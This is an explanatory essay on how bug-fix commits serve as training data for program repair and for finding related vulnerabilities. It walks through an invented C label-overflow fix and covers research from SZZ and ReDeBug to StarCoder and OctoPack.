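# Bug-fix commits as training data for program repair and for finding related vulnerabilities

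## What a bug-fix commit records

A bug-fix commit is an entry in a software project's history that records the correction of a bug in the code, along with a message, an author and a date. Language models learn program repair from these commits by learning to remove a known bug without breaking the program. The same commits can also lead a model to similar bugs that nobody has fixed. Google Project Zero (2024), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, reported that the Big Sleep agent found one such bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine, by starting from a recent commit. Because both uses draw on the same data, an AI developer who tries to limit the second by data filtering, which means removing chosen material from a training corpus, might also harm the first.

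Most open-source projects keep their history in a program called Git. According to Git's glossary, each commit stores a snapshot of the whole project rather than the changes. Each commit also points to the one before it, and Git compares the two snapshots to produce a diff, which shows the lines removed and added. Anyone with a copy of the history can therefore recover the entire program as it was just before and just after a fix.

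### A fix commit in C

The commit below is an invented example from a small photo viewer that reads a text label from each image file. The first byte of the file gives the label's length, and the label follows. The viewer copies the label into a 32-byte array.

```
commit 7c41e0b95d2a
Author: Ines Calder
Date:   Tue Mar 4 2025

    label: reject labels that do not fit the array

    read_label() takes the length of a label from the image file and
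    copies that many bytes into a 32-byte array. It never compares the
    two sizes. A file with a longer label overwrites the memory after
    the array, and the viewer crashes.

    Return an error for such files, as we already do for empty labels.

    Fixes: e93b12d07f64 ("label: read labels from image files")

--- a/label.c
+++ b/label.c
@@ -41,7 +41,7 @@
 {
     size_t n = in[0];
 
-    if (n == 0)
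+    if (n == 0 || n >= sizeof(p->label))
         return -1;
     memcpy(p->label, in + 1, n);
     p->label[n] = '\0';
--- a/test_label.c
+++ b/test_label.c
@@ -20,3 +20,11 @@
     in[0] = 0;
     assert(read_label(&p, in) == -1);
 }
+
+void test_label_too_long(void)
+{
+    unsigned char in[256] = { 32 };
+    struct photo p;
+
+    assert(read_label(&p, in) == -1);
+}
```

The commit removes lines marked with a minus sign, adds lines marked with a plus sign, and leaves lines marked with a space unchanged. The numbers between the @ signs show where each block starts and how many lines it covers. The first block starts at line 41 and covers seven lines in both the old and new versions of the file.

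In the old code, `n` is the length that the file declares, and `memcpy` copies `n` bytes into the array. The length is stored in one byte, so it can be as high as 255, and C does not stop the viewer from writing 255 bytes into a 32-byte array. The new condition rejects any file that declares too long a label before the copy happens. It uses "greater than or equal" because C marks the end of a text with an extra zero byte, so a 32-character label needs 33 bytes. The test therefore uses 32, the smallest invalid length.

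This kind of mistake is called an out-of-bounds write, and it is listed as *CWE-787* in MITRE's public list of common software weaknesses. The shortest example in that entry creates an array of three numbers and then assigns a value to a fourth. An out-of-bounds write can crash the program or corrupt memory. In some cases, an attacker can use it to overwrite the data that determines which instruction the computer executes next, and so run their own code.

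### Four lessons from one commit

The removed line and its surroundings point to the code that was wrong. Somebody has already done the laborious work of noticing the failure and tracing it to one place among thousands of lines. The removed line, `if (n == 0)`, is a correct but incomplete check, and a reader can see what it lacks only by comparing the two versions. These versions of the same code, from just before and just after a fix, are called a fix pair. Many fixes remove no lines. The example in *CommitShield* (2025), a paper on tracking how vulnerabilities enter and leave a code base, is a security fix that adds four lines to guard against a crash on empty (NULL) values.

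The added line shows how to correct the bug. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new, so a machine can check the fix. But a repair that cut long labels down to 31 characters would be just as safe and still fail the test, because Calder chose to reject files with long labels.

Only the commit message records what the developer thought the cause was. It rules out an explanation that a reader might infer from the diff alone, that some file standard limits labels to 31 characters. Its last line follows a convention from Linux and names the earlier commit that introduced the bug, so that a maintainer can tell which versions contain the bug. *Submitting patches*, in the Linux kernel documentation, asks contributors to describe the underlying problem, then its effect on users, then the change in technical detail, and to solve only one problem at a time.

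Many commit messages fall short of this. *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (2026) is a large replication of an earlier study that found security commit messages too uninformative to support a working system for sorting fixes by urgency. In the replication, messages were less informative in commits that followed the Conventional Commits specification, a popular message template, than in commits that didn't. Even a full message records one person's diagnosis, which may be wrong.

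The last lesson is what to look for elsewhere. Stripped of its particulars, the label bug is a length that comes from a file and governs a copy, with no comparison to the size of the destination. Suppose the viewer also reads captions, and that `caption.c` contains this line:

```
memcpy(p->caption, in + 1, in[0]);
```

If the caption array has fewer than 255 bytes, this is a variant, an unfixed bug that shares a cause or pattern with one already fixed. The commit contains nothing about captions, but someone who understands the fix knows what to search for.

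GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* defines variant analysis as using a known vulnerability as a seed to find similar problems. When the starting point is a past change, that change is called the seed commit. Security teams worked this way well before language models could help. Microsoft (2018) described how its engineers, after finding a bug's root cause, wrote queries for code with a similar meaning and stored them centrally to rerun later. Writing such a query takes an expert who can say precisely what "similar" means, while a language model can start from the commit itself.

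Fuzzing is another way to find bugs, and it doesn't require understanding them. A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of generated or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. It would probably find the label bug quickly, because seven in eight possible values of the first byte are too large, but it is less effective at finding bugs that need a rare combination of conditions. An agent, by contrast, is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It can open files, run a debugger, and use the output to choose its next step.

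### Vulnerabilities and silent fixes

A bug is a defect in code or in its specification, including missing code. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The photo viewer's missing check is a vulnerability because people open images that strangers send them. It would be just a bug if the viewer opened only files that it had written itself.

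*Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, 2024), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats a vulnerability as a causal chain. In the photo viewer, the chain runs from the missing comparison to a length too large for the array, then to a write beyond the array's end, and finally to whatever an attacker does with the damaged memory. Correcting the bug at the start resolves the vulnerability, while correcting a later link only mitigates it. A good fix commit therefore shows where the chain starts, which the official description of a vulnerability does not always do.

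That description is the CVE record, an entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier. A record must name at least one affected product and must normally give the type or cause of the flaw. Bojanova uses Heartbleed, a flaw from 2014, as an example of a record that misidentifies the cause. The record presents the final error, a read beyond the end of a buffer, as the root cause, although a missing check on the input came first.

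A CVE identifier is assigned to a vulnerability, not to its fix, and a record can exist before anyone has written a fix. Collecting security fixes, meaning fix commits that correct a vulnerability, therefore often requires matching records to commits afterward. *Favia* (2026), which presents an agent for this task, reports that the Linux kernel has more than 1.4 million commits, only a small fraction of which fix vulnerabilities. A commit can also resemble a security fix without correcting the vulnerability. One commit discussed in the paper escapes slashes much as a real security fix does but leaves the reported vulnerability open.

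Developers sometimes make the matching harder on purpose. A silent fix is a security fix whose message does not mention security. *Fixseeker* (2025) traces the practice to guidelines for coordinated disclosure, which recommend leaving security out of commit messages. Publishing the commit reveals the corrected code while many users are still running the old version, and a frank message would help attackers find the flaw. Calder could have committed the same diff under the words "label: tidy up length check". Attackers, or AI developers filtering a corpus, would then miss it if they searched for "overflow" or "crash". The message would no longer give the cause, but the diff would still contain the faulty code, the correction and the pattern to look for.

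### Where commits enter training

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Commits can serve as training data in every phase, in different forms.

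In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large and varied corpus. If that corpus holds only the latest version of each project, it contains Calder's corrected function and her test, but no sign that the function was ever wrong. Including the commit history adds the message and the diff, and the model learns to predict one from the other.

Mid-training comes between pretraining and the final tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* notes that the term has no standard definition, but mid-training typically uses a smaller, more specialised dataset than pretraining, with some of the general corpus mixed in. Developers use this stage to strengthen coding, among other abilities, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It would suit commits in bulk, perhaps with the old code and the message placed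 before the correction. Pull requests, which are proposed sets of commits with their description and review discussion, could be used in the same way.

According to *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025), the final tuning, or post-training, relies mainly on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers. A fix pair supplies an example, with the old function and a bug report as the question and Calder's version as the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Here the commit can supply the old code as the problem and the new test to score each attempt. The model may never see Calder's correction, so a filter that checks only for diffs would miss this use.

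### In the weights and in context

Training on a bug-fix commit, in any phase, changes the model's weights. A model can also learn from a commit that a user or tool puts in its prompt. Researchers call the first in-weights learning and the second in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also makes this distinction.

A model assigns a probability p(y | P, x; θ) to an output y, where x is the request, P is the other material in the prompt, and θ is the weights. Training on Calder's commit changes θ, while pasting the commit into the prompt changes only P. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) therefore calls in-context learning "ephemeral and memoryless". The model retains nothing from the commit unless the next prompt includes it again. What the model learns in training persists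 across conversations, but it is a general tendency drawn from thousands of fixes, and the model may be unable to reproduce any one of them. A commit in the prompt is available word for word.

The two sources also depend on each other. A model can recognise the bug in `caption.c` from Calder's diff only if it has already learned from training what `memcpy` does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and attributes the success of in-context learning to knowledge already in the model, which the examples only bring out. That explanation is incomplete, because *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* also includes cases in which a model learns an unfamiliar language from its prompt. The agent in Google Project Zero's SQLite work had both sources. Its prompt contained a commit's message and diff, and the researchers remarked that the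 agent seemed to know more about SQLite than they did.

Filtering training data changes only the model's weights. The commits stay public, and an agent with access to a project's history can read any of them with a single command. Filtering fix histories out of training would prevent little if a seed commit and general knowledge of C are enough to find the caption bug. It would prevent more if a model recognizes the pattern only because it has trained on thousands of fix pairs, but it could then also weaken program repair, which learns from the same pairs.

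## Learning from fix histories before language models, 2005 to 2020

Some researchers compared code before and after bug fixes to learn how programmers correct mistakes. Others took the old code from security fixes and searched for places where it was still in use. Both groups first had to identify the fixes among millions of other commits. An algorithm published in 2005 could do this and trace each bug to the change that introduced it.

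### Tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it

Unlike Calder's, most fix commits do not name the commit that introduced the bug. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, described how to find that commit automatically, and their method became known as SZZ after their initials.

SZZ first searches commit messages for numbers that could be bug numbers in the project's database, as in "Fixed bug 53784". It gives each possible link between a commit and a bug report two scores. The wording score rises if the number follows a word such as "bug" or if the message contains a keyword such as "fixed". The report score rises by one for each condition that holds: developers marked the bug as fixed, the report's title appears in the message, the author of the change was assigned to the bug, and the report has a changed file attached. SZZ accepts a link if the report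 score is at least two, or if it is one and the wording also supports the link. This keeps "Updated copyrights to 2004" from counting as a fix for bug number 2004.

SZZ then traces each line that the fix changed or deleted to the revision that last touched it. In the paper's example, revision 1.18 of a file fixes a bug by changing lines 20 and 40 and deleting line 60. SZZ goes back to revision 1.17, the last one with the bug, and finds that these lines were last touched in revisions 1.11, 1.14 and 1.16. Git's command for this lookup is `git blame`.

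Finally, SZZ compares dates. A user reported the bug in April 2003, but revisions 1.14 and 1.16 date from May and June, so they cannot have caused the reported failure. That leaves revision 1.11, from February. SZZ makes an exception for a late revision that was itself an attempted fix or that looks like the cause of another bug.

Śliwerski and colleagues ran SZZ on the histories of Eclipse, a programming tool, and Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. They linked about half of the fixed bugs in each project to a change. In Eclipse, fixes were almost three times as likely as other changes to need a later fix. Other researchers later used SZZ to label training data for defect prediction, which estimates where undiscovered bugs are likely to be.

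SZZ assumes that the lines a fix removes are the ones that introduced the bug. This assumption could fail for Calder's fix, which replaced the line `if (n == 0)`. Suppose the viewer originally copied labels with no checks, and a later commit added that line to reject empty ones. SZZ would pick the later commit, although the copying code introduced the bug. If Calder had put her check on a new line instead, SZZ would have had no removed line to trace.

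Both kinds of failure are common. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) used 76,046 Linux fixes whose developers had named the commit that introduced the bug. About 17.5% of the fixes only added lines. More than 13% of the commits that introduced bugs had no files in common with the fix. In one case, a developer changed a constant that several files shared but missed a file that then needed a unit conversion, and the fix changed only that file.

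Researchers score SZZ by its precision and recall. If *C* is the set of commits that really introduced a bug and *S* is the set that the algorithm returns, then:

precision = |*C* ∩ *S*| / |*S*|  and  recall = |*C* ∩ *S*| / |*C*|

In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021), Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues tested the basic algorithm on 1,115 fixes from many projects. Its recall was 0.69 and its precision was 0.39, so it found most of the true causes, but about six in ten of the commits it flagged were wrong. Later versions ignore changes to formatting, and some also ignore refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does. A version that keeps only the most recent candidate had a higher precision, 0.66, but a lower recall, 0.57. On the Linux fixes, all six versions that Lyu and colleagues tried scored between 0.40 and 0.60 on both measures.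 The developers' own labels are imperfect too, as Lyu and colleagues judged that 81% of a sample of 383 clearly pointed to the cause.

Commit messages contain much of what line tracing misses. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 79 Java fixes and each project's earlier history, without telling it how to search. In about 80% of runs, the agent read a list of past commits before it opened any diff, and it used the messages to choose which commits to inspect. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.771, compared with 0.696 for the best of ten earlier methods, and rose to 0.938 after the researchers corrected wrong labels and unclear cases in the test set. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a corpus of diffs without messages would lose useful evidence about where bugs come from.

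### Turning past fixes into new patches

Early repair systems did not need fix histories. GenProg, for example, altered a program at random and kept versions that passed its tests. But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild* (Tufano, Watson and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier finding that most of the patches reported for several such systems were incorrect. Many simply deleted part of what the program did. Past fixes offered examples of changes that programmers had wanted.

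Kim, Nam and colleagues (2013) built a system called PAR on this idea and described it in *Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches*. They inspected more than 60,000 human patches by hand, found several recurring patterns, and turned them into templates that a program could apply. A template for the label bug might add a size check before a copy. PAR produced patches for 27 of 119 real bugs, and GenProg produced patches for 16. The researchers also surveyed 89 students and 164 developers, who found PAR's patches more acceptable than GenProg's.

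Monperrus (2014) strongly disagreed with key points of the PAR paper in *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"*, an essay on how researchers should define and evaluate automatic repair. Acceptability is a different measure from correctness, since a patch can look like something a colleague would write without fixing the bug.

Prophet used past fixes to choose among candidate patches. Long and Rinard, in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code* (2016), trained a statistical model on successful human patches from open-source projects. In outline, the model gives each candidate a probability with two factors:

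P(edit, place | program) = P(place | program) × P(edit | place, program)

The first factor estimates where the bug is from the program's test results. The second depends on features of the edit and the code around it, such as how the edit uses a variable that also appears nearby. Training sets a weight for each feature to make the human patches as probable as possible. To repair a new bug, Prophet generates many candidate patches, ranks them, and tests them in that order. Long and Rinard evaluated it on 69 real defects from eight open-source projects. Because the model describes correct code in general, it can learn from one project and rank patches for another.

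At Facebook, Getafix automated the search for fix patterns, which PAR's developers had done by hand. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at the company, describes how it works. Engineers give Getafix pairs of code versions from before and after a fix. It converts each version into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure, then compares the two trees to extract the edits and groups similar edits together. The resulting patterns range from narrow to general, and Getafix can find them even when a commit also contains unrelated changes.

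Each pattern has a "before" and an "after". Getafix searches faulty code for places that match the "before", rewrites them to match the "after", and ranks the results by how likely they are to be correct. Facebook's developers see its suggestions during code review, next to warnings from a tool that checks code without running it. A typical warning is that a pointer might be null.

The "before" half of such a pattern describes buggy code, so learning a repair also produces something to search for. The Facebook study used Getafix for a third purpose, as the core of a mutation testing tool called Mutation Monkey. In mutation testing, engineers plant bugs in a program to see whether the tests catch them.

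Tufano and colleagues replaced explicit patterns with a neural network. They searched public GitHub activity from March 2011 to October 2017 and selected about 10 million commits whose messages contained "fix" or "solve" along with "bug", "issue", "problem" or "error". Two of the researchers checked a sample of 384 and judged that 97.6% were real fixes. The team then kept only fixes to Java code that changed no more than five Java files, which left 787,178 commits. Splitting these into individual methods produced about 2.3 million pairs of methods before and after a fix.

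Programmers invent so many names that a network of that period could not learn them all. The researchers therefore replaced most names with placeholders such as `VAR_1` and `METHOD_2`, and kept 272 common names and values, including `i`, `size` and `0`. This cut the vocabulary to about 430 words. One of their example fixes corrects a method that should return the smallest number in a list. The old version returns the first number instead, and its size check accepts empty lists. The new version calls `min` if the list has at least one number, and otherwise returns `null`. Because the researchers kept the name `min`, the network can learn to write it.

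The network translated buggy code into corrected code, as if they were two languages. It reproduced the developer's fix exactly in 9% to 50% of cases, depending on how many candidate patches it generated. An exact match is a strict test, because a different patch may be just as good. But the higher figure requires a person or a set of tests to choose the right patch from a list. The task was also easier than repair in practice, because the network was given the faulty method and did not have to find it.

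Tufano and colleagues used commit messages only to select the data and did not show them to the network. They therefore showed that a network can learn some repairs from fix pairs alone, at least when the bug fits inside one short method. They did not test how much an explanation of the bug would help.

### Searching for copies that nobody fixed

Security researchers used the old code in a fix pair more directly, to search for unfixed copies of it. Programmers often copy code from one project to another, and a fix to the original does not reach the copies. Anyone who has the security fix can run this search.

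Jang, Agrawal and Brumley, in *ReDeBug* (2012), did this for entire operating systems. ReDeBug first removes comments, extra spaces and differences in capitalisation from every source file. It then moves through the file four lines at a time and stores a compact fingerprint of each group of four. From a security fix, it takes the lines that the fix removed and the unchanged lines around them, and it processes these in the same way. If *P* is the set of four-line groups from the old code and *F* is the set from some other file, ReDeBug calculates:

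containment = |*P* ∩ *F*| / |*P*|

In their experiments, Jang and colleagues reported a match only when every group from the old code also appeared in the other file. Many fixes only add a check, which also causes difficulty for SZZ. Because a tool cannot search directly for a missing line, the surrounding lines give it something to search for.

Jang and colleagues used ReDeBug to check 376 security-related patches against 2.1 billion lines of code, and found 15,546 unpatched copies of the old code in less than eight minutes. Preparing the database took far longer, roughly 50 hours at ReDeBug's rate of about 700,000 lines a minute. One patch to Expat, a library that reads XML files, replaced `!=` with `<` in a single line. The old line was still present in 386 other places.

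Only 61% of the 1,354 matches in one version of the Debian operating system were in code that the finished program included, so not every copy was a working vulnerability. The team reported 1,532 matches to Debian's security team and developers, who had confirmed 145 as real bugs by the time of publication. Jang and colleagues also warned that an attacker who had prepared the database in advance could use one laptop to find thousands of potentially vulnerable programs within minutes of a patch's release.

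VUDDY, from 2017, could recognise copies of vulnerable functions even when names in the code had been changed. To collect these functions, Kim, Woo and colleagues searched the histories of eight well-known code repositories for commit messages that mention a CVE identifier, which misses silent fixes. They recovered the pre-fix versions of 5,664 vulnerable functions from 9,770 patches.

VUDDY replaces the names of parameters, variables, data types and called functions with placeholders, much as Tufano and colleagues did when they prepared their fix pairs. It then removes spaces and comments and reduces the remaining text to its length and a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Two functions match if both values are the same. Tufano and colleagues used the function from before the fix to teach a model the correction, while VUDDY stores it to find matching functions.

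VUDDY found 133,812 matches across 25,253 GitHub projects. The team also manually checked a smaller set of 206 matches from an Android phone's software. All were unpatched copies, and VUDDY found 40 of them only because of the placeholders. In another case, VUDDY started from a 2008 fix to ext2, a Linux file system, and found the same flaw in nilfs2, a file system with very similar code but different names. Nobody had fixed the flaw there for eight years.

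Neither tool would find the caption bug in the photo viewer from Calder's fix, because the two bugs share only their cause, which neither tool represents. The old label code stores the length in a variable, checks whether it is zero, and copies the text. The caption code does everything in a single call to `memcpy`. ReDeBug would not find four lines in common. VUDDY would calculate a different hash, because the functions contain different statements and not just different names.

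Looser matching does not solve the problem, because a corrected function usually looks almost the same as the vulnerable one, often differing by a single `if` statement. Kim, Woo and colleagues demonstrated this on the Apache web server. VUDDY reported nine vulnerable copies, all of them real. SourcererCC, which accepted functions with 70% similarity, made 56 reports, of which 54 were false. DECKARD made 462 reports at 85% similarity, four of which were correct. Many of the false reports were functions that Apache's developers had already fixed. However, VUDDY's strict matching missed two vulnerable functions because somebody had edited unrelated lines in them. Both of the other tools found these functions.

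### Variant analysis by hand

Human experts did the work of finding bugs with the same cause but different code until 2024, when agents such as Big Sleep began to do some of it. Stone (2022), a researcher at Google Project Zero, described the experts' method. They begin with root cause analysis, working out the underlying flaw and, if possible, how it got into the code. Then they look for the same pattern elsewhere and examine the affected component more closely. They may also modify a fuzzer after working out why it missed the bug.

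Researchers also study the fix itself, because it may block one attack without removing the flaw. Stone described a Windows patch that closed the route a known exploit had taken, but attackers then reached the same flaw by a different route. In an iOS component, Apple addressed an overflow by checking that a size was not too large, but did not check whether it was too small. Anyone who reads such a fix carefully can notice the missing case, whether they intend to report it or exploit it.

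Stone's counts of zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before a fix is available, show how often attackers benefit from bugs like these. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that 25% of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to vulnerabilities that were already public. By 15 June 2022, researchers had detected and disclosed 18 zero-days that year, and at least nine were variants of bugs that vendors had already patched. Four of the nine were variants of zero-days from 2021. Google's Threat Analysis Group later took over the count from Project Zero, and Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, reported that 17 of the 41 zero-days in all of 2022 were variants (41%).

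These figures include only attacks that somebody detected and made public. Stone also uses "variant" broadly, to include old bugs that came back. One of the nine was a flaw in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, which developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016.

The figures also don't show that attackers learned from fix commits. Five of the nine variants from early 2022 were in Windows, iOS and Atlassian's Confluence, which are proprietary products without a public commit history. Attackers can study fixes to those products by comparing released versions, or they can start from an earlier exploit. The other four variants were in products built on open-source code, where anyone could read the earlier fix. One of these affected Google's Pixel phones, and Stone listed it as the same bug found earlier in a different part of Linux.

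## How commits entered the training data of code models, 2021 to 2024

In 2018, Tufano and colleagues trained a network on pairs of Java methods, each a buggy method and its corrected version, and fixing buggy methods was all it could do. Code models from 2021 onward were trained on far larger collections of text, mostly ordinary files, and could complete, edit or explain code in many languages. Commits became a regular part of the training data around 2023. To include them, developers of open models first had to decide how to represent a commit as a single sequence of text.

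### Three ways to write a commit as text

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it, so the order of a commit's parts determines which parts the model learns to predict from which.

Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, described a model with 15.5 billion parameters that an open collaboration called BigCode trained on permissively licensed code from GitHub. Their format for commits puts the old code first, then the message, then the new code, with a special token in front of each part. With words in place of those tokens, Calder's fix to the photo viewer would look like this:

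```
[token: old code follows]
    if (n == 0)
        return -1;
[token: message follows]
label: reject labels that do not fit the array
[token: new code follows]
    if (n == 0 || n >= sizeof(p->label))
        return -1;
```

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the real text a low probability. If *b* is the old code, *m* the message and *a* the new code, the loss on a commit in this order splits into three parts:

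−log p(b, m, a) = −log p(b) − log p(m | b) − log p(a | b, m)

The p(a | b, m) term of the loss falls as the model gets better at changing code on request, which is repair. The p(m | b) term falls as the model gets better at predicting, from the old code alone, what the developer changed, which for a fix commit means finding the bug. The p(b) term falls as the model gets better at writing the old code, including the bug. This format therefore provides some training in finding bugs as well as repairing them, although a message of a few words contributes little to the total loss.

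A plain diff is shorter, because it leaves out most of the code that stays the same:

```
@@ -44 +44 @@
-    if (n == 0)
+    if (n == 0 || n >= sizeof(p->label))
```

To write a diff, a model has to give the right line numbers, and models are bad at counting lines. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore numbered every line of the old code so that the model could copy the numbers. They also dropped the unchanged lines that diffs usually include for context. After tuning on this format, SantaCoder, a small model, fixed 9.9% of the Python bugs in their test, compared with 3.8% after tuning on StarCoder's format and 7.1% with no tuning. The numbered format had trouble with inserted lines, because each insertion shifts the numbers of all the lines below it. This is a drawback for security fixes, many of which only insert a check.

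Muennighoff and colleagues also used an instruction form, in which the message is a request and the new code is the answer. The word "Question" comes before the request and the old code, and the word "Answer" comes before the new code. For Calder's fix, the request would be "Reject labels that do not fit the array", followed by the old function. The answer would be the complete new function, including the lines that she left alone:

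```
    size_t n = in[0];

    if (n == 0 || n >= sizeof(p->label))
        return -1;
    memcpy(p->label, in + 1, n);
    p->label[n] = '\0';
```

Real commit messages often work poorly as requests for code changes. For example, a sample record from the OctoPack data on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, has the message "Change to sin() function with noise". The new code plots a noisy sine curve instead of random points, but it also raises the number of points from 20 to 30 and changes the range of the horizontal axis, which nobody could have worked out from the message.

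### Which commits the filters kept

StarCoder's training data included 7.7 million commits, about 4% of the mix. Li and colleagues kept only commits that changed a single file, removed those with empty or automatic messages, and discarded some of the very small and very large changes. A commit usually changes a tiny part of a file, so training on whole files would have mostly taught the model to copy unchanged code. They therefore showed the model the whole file only 20% of the time and otherwise showed it a window of up to 32 lines around the change.

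Muennighoff and colleagues collected commits on a larger scale. They began with an archive of GitHub activity up to 2016 that lists more than 145 million commits. They filtered these by licence and message, again kept only single-file changes, and downloaded each file as it was before and after the commit. The resulting dataset, CommitPack, contains nearly four terabytes of data in 350 programming languages.

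CommitPackFT is a subset of CommitPack for instruction tuning, with 742,273 commits totaling about two gigabytes. Its filters keep commits whose subject lines read like instructions. A subject must have more than four words and start with a capitalized verb from a fixed list, such as "Fix" or "Verify". The old and new versions of the file must total between 50 and 768 tokens. SZZ relied on bug and issue numbers to connect commits to bug reports, but CommitPackFT excludes commits whose subjects cite these numbers, since a model cannot look them up.

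Both collections would have excluded Calder's commit because it changes two files, as she added a test along with the fix. CommitPackFT would have excluded it even without the test. After the filters strip the prefix "label:", her subject line starts with a lowercase letter, and "reject" is not on the list of verbs.

In CommitPackFT, the average message has about ten words, too few for a diagnosis like Calder's. The average file has 59 words before the change and 78 after it. The data therefore consists mostly of small additions to very short files, and a fix in a large C program would rarely qualify. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, sorted the Python commits by purpose and labeled about a fifth as bug fixes.

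### What tuning on commits did for repair

To measure repair, Muennighoff and colleagues built a benchmark called HumanEvalFix. They took 164 short programming problems in six languages and put a bug into each solution by hand. For example, one function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The buggy version subtracts one number from the other but does not take the absolute value, so any negative difference counts as close. The model receives the buggy function and its tests, and must write a version that passes. The score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For most models, they estimated it from 20 attempts per problem.

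OctoPack tuned StarCoder on several sets of instruction data and compared the results on Python problems. OASST is a collection of chat dialogues, few of which contain code. Self-Instruct consists of about 5,000 exercises that StarCoder itself generated, and xP3x draws on existing programming benchmarks. Another set was a random sample of 5,000 commits from CommitPackFT.

| Tuning data | HumanEvalFix, Python (pass@1) |
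|---|---|
| None | 8.7% |
| OASST | 23.1% |
| Self-Instruct | 23.6% |
| Self-Instruct and OASST | 24.9% |
| xP3x and OASST | 28.4% |
| CommitPackFT and OASST | 30.4% |
| All four | 31.4% |
| None, with the prompt in StarCoder's commit format | 32.7% |

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that CommitPackFT was critical for repair, but the table supports a weaker claim. Chat dialogues with almost no code produced most of the improvement, presumably by teaching the model to follow instructions. Adding commits raised the score by another seven points, while adding xP3x instead raised it by five, a difference of about three problems out of 164.

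In the last row, StarCoder with no tuning did better than any tuned version when prompted with the problem written as a commit, with the buggy code, a message asking for a fix, and the token that announces new code. It averaged 30.5% across the six languages, compared with 27.0% for OctoCoder, the version tuned on CommitPackFT and OASST. StarCoder had therefore learned to repair these bugs in pretraining, and tuning mainly helped it use that skill in response to ordinary requests.

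StarCoder was pretrained on commits and a great deal of other code, and Muennighoff and colleagues did not train a second version without commits to isolate their effect. They did train a model with SantaCoder's design on only CommitPack. It solved 3.2% of the Python problems, while SantaCoder, trained on ordinary files, solved 6.5% after the same amount of training. The comparison is not quite fair to commits, because the commit model was trained on six languages and SantaCoder on only three, but it provides no evidence that commits can replace ordinary code.

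Another of their experiments is relevant to the split between finding and repairing bugs. They repeated the tuning but calculated the loss only on the answers, so this tuning did not train the model to predict the old code or the message. The HumanEvalFix score fell only from 30.4% to 29.8%. Removing the p(b) and p(m | b) parts from the loss may therefore do little harm to repair. The evidence is thin, though, because the tuning was short and StarCoder had already been trained on millions of commits.

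Training on commits may also have taught models to limit their edits. Many models of the time returned the buggy function unchanged or added new bugs while rewriting it. They struggled most with bugs that required deleting code. OctoCoder fixed 17% of these, and WizardCoder, a model of similar size tuned on data from OpenAI's models, fixed 11%. But WizardCoder did better when the bug was a wrong value, and slightly better on the Python problems overall. GPT-4 scored highest in every language, averaging 47.8%.

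### What ordinary code files teach

A snapshot of source files without their commit history still contains the results of every earlier fix. It includes thousands of size checks before calls to `memcpy`, and tests that specify what functions should do. A model trained on it learns what correct code usually looks like, which is enough for some repairs.

In a second version of HumanEvalFix, the model gets a written description of the function instead of the tests, so it can ignore the buggy code and write the function from scratch. GPT-4's average score was 80.7% on this version, up from 47.8% with the tests, and OctoCoder's was 48.7%, up from 27.0%. Repairing a short function with a clear description mostly means writing it correctly. Few functions in a large project come with such a description, and a developer who asks for a fix usually doesn't want the whole function rewritten.

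Ordinary files also contain bugs, and nothing in them marks which lines are wrong. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested what models write at places where a programmer once made a mistake. They started with a public dataset of Java bugs that developers had fixed by changing one statement, then removed duplicates and fixes that came with other changes, leaving 16,899 bugs. They had each model continue the code from just before the buggy statement and checked whether it wrote the original bug, the developer's fix or something else.

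The larger version of Codex, the OpenAI model behind the programming assistant Copilot, wrote the bug in 4,452 cases, the fix in 2,267, and neither in the other 10,180. The researchers inspected a sample of the cases with neither by hand and found that about 90% were wrong. Two other families of models, PolyCoder and CodeGen, also wrote more bugs than fixes at every size.

Developers had fixed all of these bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI collected Codex's training data in 2020 or later, so an up-to-date copy of each project would have contained the fix. Old copies of the code elsewhere on GitHub, like the unpatched copies ReDeBug found in Debian, could account for some of the repeated bugs. Codex may also have repeated bugs because the buggy statement was more natural to write. The model gave its bugs and its fixes about the same probability. The bugs it repeated had also lasted longer,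 with a median of 265 commits before developers fixed them, compared with 106 for the bugs where it wrote the fix.

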